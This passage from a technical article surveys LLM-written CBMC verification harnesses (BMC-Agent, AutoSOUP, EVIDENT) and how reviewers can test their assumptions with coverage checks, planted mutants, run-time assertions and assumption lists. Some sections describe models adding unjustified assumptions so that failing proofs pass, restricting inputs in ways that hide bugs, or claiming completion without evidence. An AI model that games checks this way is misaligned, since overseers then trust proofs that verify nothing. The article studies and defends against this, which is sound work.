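- It puts the real functions back in place of the stubs and runs CBMC again.
- It compiles a small program that calls the function with the same input, and watches for a crash.
- It filters out known kinds of impossible state, and a model reviews the rest.

A crash shows that the function mishandles the input, but not that any real caller could supply it, because the input came from the small program itself.

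If the counterexample looks unrealistic, a model proposes a refinement. The refinement can change a setting such as the loop bound, tighten the function's precondition, or strengthen the contract of a called function. In the May version, BMC-Agent also treated a counterexample as unrealistic when the model couldn't decide. This avoided false alarms but sent doubtful cases to the step that adds assumptions.

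### When a refinement is admissible

Suppose a refinement replaces a precondition with a stricter one, P′, or a stub's contract with a stricter one, Q′. Let w be the counterexample that prompted the change, and let M′ be the set of executions that the refined proof still allows. Four conditions then have to hold:

```
w ∉ M′                            the counterexample is gone
M′ ≠ ∅                            some executions remain
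A(c) ⊆ P′  for every caller c     P′ allows every state c can pass
R(g) ⊆ Q′  for every stubbed g    Q′ allows every result of the real g
```

The conditions on callers and stubs are the two halves of assume-guarantee reasoning. For `load`, Q′ might limit the return value of `read_count` to at most 16. If the real function can return 20, then 20 is in R(g) but not in Q′, so the refinement isn't admissible, even though it removes the counterexample and leaves many executions to check.

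BMC-Agent reruns CBMC after every refinement, which shows whether the counterexample is gone. It also has a rule against proofs that check nothing, which covers the condition that some executions remain.

A separate guard rejects a precondition that excludes legitimate calls, or a stub contract that doesn't fit the real function. But the guard can check a precondition only against the callers that BMC-Agent has found, so a precondition that passes may still exclude legitimate calls from callers that BMC-Agent missed.

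Over 611 refinement iterations, the guard rejected 95 proposed tightenings, so models evidently propose unjustified assumptions often enough to need such a check. The rejection count doesn't show how many unjustified assumptions the guard accepted.

The guard also doesn't help when a contract's postcondition is too weak, because CBMC then finds no counterexample and there is nothing to validate or refine. Sun and colleagues describe this as the main way the tool can silently miss a bug.

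Loop bounds are another gap. The May version used a default bound of 4, and the unwinding assertion fails for `load` at that bound. BMC-Agent could raise the bound or tighten the assumptions until the loop is short enough. Limiting the count to 3 would make both the failure and the overflow at index 16 disappear. The guard should reject that limit, because the real `read_count` returns larger numbers. Still, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can't find bugs that need more passes through the loop than the bound allows.

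### Fixes accepted into Linux

Linux maintainers decide independently whether a fix is right, so their decisions are an outside check on BMC-Agent's reports. By 23 November 2026, they had merged 14 of 42 proposed fixes.

| What the merged fixes correct | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Drivers that shut down clocks or other resources after a failed suspend | 6 |
| Drivers that ignore or mishandle a clock that fails to start | 4 |
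| Wrong power state or reference count when a device is added or removed | 3 |
| A redundant clean-up step in a network driver | 1 |

These are mostly mistakes in rarely used error handling, which ordinary testing seldom reaches. CBMC's default checks probably wouldn't have found most of them without a contract describing what the driver should do.

Sun and colleagues also confirmed 68 defects in eleven other projects, including 32 in U-Boot, ten in the multimedia framework GPAC and two in the JSON processor jq. The jq maintainers fixed both of theirs and published a security advisory for each. To trigger several of the U-Boot defects, an attacker would have to get the device to load a prepared disk or memory card.

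In the May version, Sun and colleagues credited the tool's precision to its filters for impossible states, its choice of checks for each function, and its reuse of information from earlier runs. In one file of the XML library libxml2, CBMC produced 127 counterexamples, and none remained at the end of the process. Plausibly, all were false alarms, because fuzzers have tested the library for years, but the filters could also have rejected real bugs. Nobody has a complete list of the file's bugs to compare the result with.

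### A precondition that only today's callers meet

Suppose `on_message` is the only caller of `load`, and it passes a 16-byte buffer. AutoSOUP starts with a buffer of any size, gets a counterexample with a small one, and infers that `dst` needs 16 bytes. It then finds `on_message`, which meets this assumption, and keeps it. BMC-Agent can infer the same precondition from the caller, and the guard would not reject it. The assumption is correct for the current program.

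If an agent then adds `on_status`, with its 8-byte buffer, the saved proof of `load` still succeeds. Rerunning all of AutoSOUP could catch the new caller, but few projects would do that after every edit, because it takes about two hours, while CBMC reruns the saved proof in a couple of minutes. BMC-Agent stores tightened contracts and reuses them in later runs, which saves work but can preserve a precondition after the callers have changed. With either system, a project would need to repeat the comparison with callers whenever someone adds or changes a call.

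Callers in another company's product are harder to account for, because searching the repository won't find them. Both systems partly address this. In RIOT, AutoSOUP found code that copies part of a web-style address into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. It traced the address back to a public function, `nanocoap_sock_post`, and found no check along the way. It reported a vulnerability without needing an existing caller that passes a long address.

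BMC-Agent similarly treats a function with no callers as an entry point. One example is `kapi_file_size` in VibeOS, which applications call through a table of function pointers. The function rejects a null pointer but reads from any other address it receives, so an invalid address can crash it.

A public function whose existing callers all satisfy its precondition, such as `read_u32`, falls between these cases. Those callers justify the precondition, so the search can end before it covers callers outside the repository.

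Whether that counts as a bug depends on who may call the function. Sun and colleagues have used different standards for this. In May, they counted 25 real bugs in an AI-written C compiler, 24 of them crashes in public helper functions. The revised paper lists seven in the same compiler. The paper's stricter rule about reachability is a likely reason for the drop, although the tool also changed.

AutoSOUP's results include six real examples of the problem among the 60 known vulnerabilities. In each case, AutoSOUP reached the dangerous line and inferred the right precondition, but found that earlier checks or the default configuration already guaranteed it. Amusuo and colleagues call these vulnerabilities unexploitable, but all six are in a public vulnerability database, and a manufacturer could make some of them exploitable again by changing the default configuration.

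### Other harness generators

It can be hard to get a harness to run at all without this much tooling. Wildberger (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Generation of Formal-Verification Harnesses for the Intel TDX Module Firmware*, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to write harnesses for firmware that isolates virtual machines on Intel processors. Engineers had spent several months on 22 of the firmware's 109 interface functions. Gemini's harnesses compiled, but only two of nine configurations produced a task that CBMC could start without an immediate error, and CBMC verified none of them.

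*HarnessLLM* (2026) describes a harness generator for Rust that takes its assumptions from existing tests. It turned 494 tests from nine libraries into 294 harnesses, which exposed six memory-safety bugs. Tests are good evidence of how a function is meant to work, but they often pass sensible inputs, so a harness that follows them too closely may exclude unusual ones.

Speed may become less of an obstacle. *LAFVT* (Jorgensen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) ran a harness generator from the AutoSOUP group on many functions in parallel, starting with those most likely to be vulnerable. This cut the time for 192 RIOT functions from 288 hours to 30, so repeating the whole process as the code changes would be more practical. Shanmuganathan and colleagues also found early evidence that different verifiers can use the same generated harness, so a project could check one proof with two tools.

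### Taking the choice of inputs away from the model

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter solution for one kind of assumption. Its system, EVIDENT, examines warnings about possible bugs in Linux drivers. A model writes a harness, but it can't choose the range of a numeric input. Eva, a Frama-C analyser that isn't a bounded model checker, then decides whether the bug can occur. For each variable, Eva calculates a set that includes every value the variable could hold.

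Their main example resembles `load`. Somewhat simplified, an audio driver fills a 16-element array like this:

```c
if (value > 16)                  /* value is a 64-bit long */
    return -EINVAL;
int n = value;                   /* keeps only 32 bits */
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = input[i];
```

The size check looks correct but accepts −4,294,967,279, which is less than 16. The program then stores that value in a 32-bit `int`, where it becomes 17, so the loop writes to `items[16]`. A model could easily limit `value` to between 0 and 16, which is reasonable for normal use but hides the bug.

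EVIDENT requires the harness to let `value` take every number its type can hold. One check looks for assignments that allow fewer values. Another compares the possible values just after the assignment with those just before the driver code starts, because one model had set an input correctly and then added its own size check before the call. EVIDENT also rejects harnesses that clear a whole structure with `memset`, since this would zero fields that the model had never examined. Two other checks confirm that the analysis reaches the suspicious line and doesn't skip earlier steps.

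Li and colleagues tested these rules with GPT-5.5 on 200 warnings, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms:

| Input values | Harness checks | Real bugs dismissed | False alarms dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| chosen by the model | no | 9 | 116 |
| full range | no | 1 | 99 |
| full range | yes | 0 | 102 |

In eight of the nine cases in the first row, the model had restricted an input too much. Codex did worse when it judged the warnings without a harness, dismissing 18 real bugs, or 11 when instructed to be especially careful. When Li and colleagues let GPT-5.5 make the final decision with EVIDENT's finished harnesses and Eva's results, it still dismissed four real bugs. In three of those cases, it misunderstood how C handles integers.

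Full ranges also cover any number that future callers might pass, but they cause more false alarms. EVIDENT failed to dismiss 58 of the 160, nine of them at least partly because the harness lacked a restriction that the real callers enforce.

The rule applies only to numbers. The model still decides which objects to create and how to connect them, so in a harness for `load` it could write `uint8_t dst[16]` when a real caller passes 8 bytes. Li and colleagues designed the checks to catch honest mistakes and don't claim the checks would stop a model trying to evade them.

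## What can a reviewer check without trusting the author?

A reviewer can test much of what the author chose by rerunning the proof with small changes. Suppose a harness for `load` uses a stub for `read_count` that returns at most 10. With a 16-byte buffer and a loop bound of 11, CBMC reports success, but it misses an overflow because the real function can return 20. A comment above the stub says that messages never exceed 10 bytes. The reviewer doesn't have to believe the comment, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

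### Loop bounds, coverage and reachability

The reviewer should start from a clean checkout, confirm that the build script compiles the product's own `load.c`, and turn on unwinding assertions. These steps catch a simplified copy of the function or a loop bound too low for the stub. They don't catch the false limit, because a loop limited to ten passes tests its condition only eleven times, so an unwinding bound of eleven satisfies the assertion.

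A reviewer can also check the proof's coverage. CBMC divides the program into blocks of straight-line code and uses the solver to determine whether any input can reach each block. In an example from CBMC's training guide, two developers wrote a first harness for FreeRTOS's `pvPortMalloc` and got no errors, but the proof covered only 40% of the function because they hadn't set up a heap. After they added one, the proof covered every line and CBMC found some integer overflows. Even then, the proof applied only to a heap with a single region, after three allocations and one release.

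Low coverage can have harmless causes too. Kolyakov and colleagues examined 124 proofs that covered less than half of their code and found that only eight were vacuous. Another 63 tested a deliberately narrow case, such as one fixed input, and in most of the rest, coverage was low because of how the tools count lines.

In the harness for `load`, coverage is complete, because a message of one byte already reaches every line. It would expose the limit of 10 if `load` contained this check:

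```c
if (n > 16)
    return;
```

The coverage report would show that no execution reaches the `return`. But a version with this check is safe anyway, so the warning appears in the case where it matters least.

A reviewer can use a deliberately false assertion to check whether any execution reaches a given point. With `assert(0)` after the loop, the run should fail, and a success would mean that no execution gets that far. Here the assertion fails, so the proof isn't vacuous, but this doesn't test the limit.

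The same check works better when it tests for a specific value. A full 16-byte message should be possible, so the reviewer can add `assert(n != 16)` after the call to `read_count` and expect it to fail. CBMC instead reports success, which shows that the model excludes full messages. To write this test, the reviewer needs to know one value that the real program can produce.

### Planted and historical bugs

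A useful proof should fail when someone adds a bug of the kind it is meant to find. Suppose the reviewer changes `i < n` to `i <= n` in `load`. With a stub limit of 16, CBMC would report a write one byte past the buffer. With the limit of 10, the highest index is 10, so only the unwinding assertion fails, because the loop now needs twelve tests. If the reviewer then raises the bound to 12, the proof passes with the bug still there, because no execution in the model gets near the end of the buffer.

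Programmers call such a deliberately faulty version a *mutant*. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes a programmer who made 32 mutants by hand to check both a long specification and the prover, which was supposed to reject every one. Tools now produce mutants automatically. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) tested its own harnesses with mutants, each made by swapping one operator or shifting one constant by one. It counted a mutant as caught only if the mutant gave a wrong output or crashed on a valid input.

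Mutants need to be counted strictly, as the unwinding assertion in `load` showed. *GateTruth* (2026), which applies mutants to benchmarks for hardware design, reports two mistakes in its own scoring. It had counted mutants that didn't compile as caught. It had also never confirmed that the original design passed the official tests, so when the test files were missing, every mutant failed because of that and one task scored 11 out of 11. After correction, 1,105 of the 1,149 mutants that compiled were caught.

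The reviewer should run the checker on the unmodified code first and then read which check failed on each mutant, because a proof may fail for reasons unrelated to the bug. Wang and colleagues found this with many of the model-written specifications that failed on faulty programs.

A mutant can survive even when the checks are sound. Replacing `i < n` with `i != n` doesn't change what `load` does, because `i` counts up to `n` one step at a time. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) treats survivors cautiously because a fault may have no visible effect within the steps the tool explores. It sends them back to the model that wrote the checks so that the model can strengthen the checks. A reviewer who does the same should keep some mutants secret, because otherwise the author can fit the harness to the ones it has seen.

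Old bugs from the project's history test a harness more realistically than swapped operators do. A good harness reports the bug in the old revision and not in the corrected one. Two of the three harnesses that Shanmuganathan and colleagues tested this way worked on another revision without changes. Old revisions can be hard to build, though. Because of outdated dependencies, Amusuo and colleagues instead undid each fix in the current code.

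Neither method exposes every false limit. If the stub returned at most 16, the proof would detect the `i <= n` error and appear sound, but it would still exclude the counts from 17 to 20 that break the real program.

### A list of what the proof takes for granted

According to the training guide's checklist, a reviewer should be able to learn from the harness, the build files or a readme what the proof checks and what it assumes. Every `__CPROVER_assume` should appear in the harness, even if it repeats one in a supporting file, and every stub should allow everything the real function can do.

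The checklist also names 13 options that should be on, including five that CBMC leaves off by default. The author must explain any that are missing. Turning one off takes very little. In projects that use the starter kit, one line in a build file is enough:

```
CBMC_FLAG_MALLOC_MAY_FAIL =
```

The blank after the equals sign removes the option, and `malloc` then never runs out of memory.

A script can collect most of this list, but searching the text for `__CPROVER_assume` misses restrictions such as `uint8_t dst[16]`, which limits callers without using that word. This harness also has a similar mistake that is on the checklist. It declares the buffer on the stack, where it can never be null, so the proof doesn't cover a null `dst`. Printing the translated program with `--show-goto-functions` shows details that aren't in the source, such as the assumptions CBMC adds when it replaces a function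 pointer with a list of targets.

For `load`, the list would contain `n <= 10`. That makes the limit easy to see, but someone still has to compare it with `read_count`.

### Testing an assumption against the real program

CBMC can make that comparison if the limit is part of a function contract for `read_count`, because the proof of the real `read_count` then fails if the function can return 11. Proving the precondition of `load` in each caller would find a caller with an 8-byte buffer. But this doesn't check what `read_count` returns, and it can't cover a caller that has no proof or belongs to another company's product.

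Copying assumptions into the program as run-time checks, as Amazon does, takes less time than writing the extra proofs. With `assert(n <= 10)` after the call, any test that uses the real function and an 11-byte message fails. The training guide strongly recommends this for all assumptions in a harness. Some teams enable the checks only in test builds, while others accept a small slowdown and keep them in the released program. The guide also says that reviewers tend to approve imperfect test code because it seems better than nothing, but examine an assertion in the product much more closely.

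A run-time check catches only the violations that the tests trigger. To search for violations more actively, an engineer can write a fuzzing target that passes arbitrary messages to the real `read_count` and stops if the result exceeds 10. Some assumptions can't be turned into run-time checks. For example, C has no general way to find out how many bytes `dst` points to, so a program can't check that part of the precondition itself.

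The table compares two limits, 10 and the more plausible 16. Both are false because the real function can return 20.

| Check | Limit of 10 | Limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Unwinding assertions | missed | missed |
| Coverage of `load.c` | missed | missed |
| `assert(0)` after the loop | missed | missed |
| `assert(n != 16)` after the call | exposed | missed |
| Planted bug, `i <= n` | exposed | missed |
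| List of assumptions | visible, not refuted | visible, not refuted |
| Precondition of `load` proved in its callers | missed | missed |
| Limit proved for the real `read_count` | exposed | exposed |
| Run-time check or fuzzing | exposed by 11 bytes or more | exposed by 17 bytes or more |

Only the last two rows expose both limits, and they are the only checks that run or analyse the real `read_count`.

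### What needs judgement

If `read_count` gets its number from a device register, its own proof needs an assumption about what the device can return. The reviewer has to read the data sheet or ask whoever designed the board if the repository doesn't document this. A test on one device can refute the assumption but can't establish it for every device.

For outside callers, the company can state in its public header that `dst` needs 16 bytes and treat a smaller buffer as the caller's mistake, or it can add a length argument. It can't rely on a stated requirement when the input comes from an attacker, as in the audio driver that Li and colleagues examined.

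Intended behaviour is the hardest thing to check, because a reviewer can't determine it from the code. For example, a limit of 10 would be correct if the product were meant to accept only 10-byte messages and the bug were in `read_count`. The training guide recommends that experts from the development team confirm each rule about valid data, then run all the existing tests with the rule turned into an assertion. If a test fails, the rule may be wrong, but the guide warns that the fault may instead be in the code or the test.

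### When a model wrote the proof

The same checks work on proofs written by a model, but there may be far more proofs to check. In the parallel run described earlier, a harness generator processed 192 functions in 30 hours. If each harness had seven preconditions, the average for AutoSOUP's FreeRTOS proofs, a reviewer would have about 1,300 preconditions to check. At five minutes each, reading them would take more than 100 hours.

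Sorting the assumptions helps because many are routine. In the 73 proofs that people wrote for Amusuo and colleagues, more than half of the restrictions on variables only required a pointer to be non-null. A limit on a number, like the one in the stub, deserves attention first.

The author's explanations deserve less weight. A person who writes "messages never exceed 10 bytes" can answer questions about where the number came from. A model's assumption and the comment explaining it may look the same whether the model read the protocol or only added the assumption to make a failing check pass. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system for proofs about real-time scheduling, doesn't accept an agent's claim that a proof is complete, or even a successful compilation, as evidence. A separate script checks that the statement to be proved hasn't changed and that the proof doesn't bypass it. For a CBMC harness,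 the useful part of an explanation is a reference the reviewer can check, such as the line of `read_count` that rejects longer messages.

### Models as reviewers

A second model can read 1,300 assumptions in an afternoon, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) had agents write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems in Verus, a verifier for Rust. It turned the specifications into ordinary code and ran them on real test cases, including inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged specifications it had written itself, it accepted 49 of 191 faulty ones and rejected 26 of 336 good ones.

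Existing executable tests for preconditions could be adapted to harnesses. Some of these tests are valid inputs that a precondition should accept. If a project has logs of real values from `read_count`, a script can check each one against the harness's assumption that `n <= 10`. A single logged value of 12 would refute that limit, without relying on a model to judge it.

A model's review also depends on what the model is given. The benchmark in *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) includes 182 defective contracts or requirements for small Dafny programs, all of which still pass the verifier. A model given both the English requirement and the contract tended to interpret the contract as stating the requirement, even when it didn't. It also flagged 20% of the good contracts as defective.

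One tool uses two models to check a contract against its requirement. The first describes the contract in English without seeing the requirement, and the second compares that description with the English requirement.

| Reviewer of Dafny contracts | Good ones accepted | Defective ones rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One model sees everything | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Two models, with a blind description | 91.7% | 94.5% |

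In both rows, the judging model got the same advice about which differences matter. When Amster and colleagues let the first model see the requirement, the share of defects caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points across four languages. With a stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the split made almost no difference, so a better model may make it unnecessary.

Applied to `load`, the first model would receive the harness without its comments and might write that the proof covers messages of up to 10 bytes. The second would compare that description with the protocol's limit of 20. The approach seems promising, but the benchmark contracts were short and self-contained, whereas a harness depends on code in other files. If nobody has written down the protocol's limit, the second model also has nothing to compare the description with. On a task closer to this one, judging driver warnings from finished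 harnesses, GPT-5.5 dismissed four of 40 real bugs.

An AI reviewer is useful for finding suspicious assumptions, which a person or a tool can then test. Its approval is weaker evidence, especially when it runs on the same model as the author.

### Separating the coder from the proof

An author's own checks tend to miss the same cases the author missed. In the study of C-to-Rust translation, 121 of 160 defects appeared only on inputs that the translation system's own check had never run. A project can reduce this problem by having a different person or agent write the proof from the requirements, without seeing the coder's stubs. Two agents running on the same model may still misread `read_count` in the same way, so it's better to use a different model, or a person for the most important limits.

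The coding agent also shouldn't be able to edit the proof. Kan and colleagues enforced their rules for Coq, described earlier, with small programs that run outside the agent and can block an edit before it takes effect. For CBMC, the protected files would be the harnesses, stubs and contracts, and the shared build files that set the options.

This slows down some legitimate work. For instance, if the agent changes `load` to go over the buffer twice, someone else has to raise the loop bound.

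Sometimes the assumptions do have to change. A script can compare the list of assumptions before and after each proposed edit and require a named person's approval for any difference. That covers a lower stub limit, a smaller loop bound or a missing option. It doesn't cover an edit to the real `read_count`, because the list stays the same. To catch that too, each entry has to record the code it describes:

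```
assumption:  read_count() returns at most 16
used by:     proof of load
depends on:  uart.c, read_count and its callees
evidence:    contract proof, 14 November
```

A change to anything on the third line then triggers a rerun of the contract proof or, if there is no proof, a new review. Entries about hardware or outside callers need a different trigger, such as a new board or a new release of the public header.

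### What the checks cost

Rerunning the proofs rarely takes too much machine time. Kolyakov and colleagues ran all 2,005 proofs in their study, including compilation and coverage, in 25.5 machine hours, plus 18.6 hours for a second attempt at the slow ones. Coverage failed for 115 of the 1,896 proofs that finished within the first time limit, so a reviewer can't always get coverage results.

Testing a proof with planted bugs multiplies the running time, because the checker runs once for each bug. Fifty bugs take about half a minute for the median proof in that study, which runs in 0.62 seconds, and about 50 minutes for a proof that runs for 61 seconds, the average in the work on embedded systems. A project could plant bugs when someone writes or changes a proof and run only the ordinary check on other edits.

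The human work takes longer, because proving a precondition in every caller may require many new harnesses and the reading described above is slow. The useful set of checks that takes the least work is probably the automatic list, a few planted bugs near the edge of each buffer, and run-time checks in test builds. The contract proofs are worth the extra work when an attacker controls the input.

### Does this only move the trust somewhere else?

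A sceptic can object that the reviewer has only replaced trust in the author of `load` with trust in the contract for `read_count`, the script that lists the assumptions, and whoever wrote the protocol's limit. Even *ProsaBuddy*'s audit depends on the Rocq prover (formerly called Coq), its compiler, several libraries and a script that nobody has formally verified.

A reviewer still has to trust the text of the proof, but there is much less of it than of the program. The proofs that Amusuo and colleagues studied averaged 20 lines, about a tenth of the length of the code they covered. A reviewer can read those lines carefully, and the assumptions in them change less often than the program. Most are also specific enough to test, unlike a claim that the author was careful. For example, a single message could disprove the assumption that `read_count` returns at most 16.

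This reply is strongest for memory safety, where CBMC supplies the properties and people write only the assumptions. A full description of what a program should do can be nearly as long as the program and just as easy to get wrong. Short text can also be wrong. Amazon's faulty rule about null pointers was a few lines of C, yet reviewers missed the fault for at least two years.
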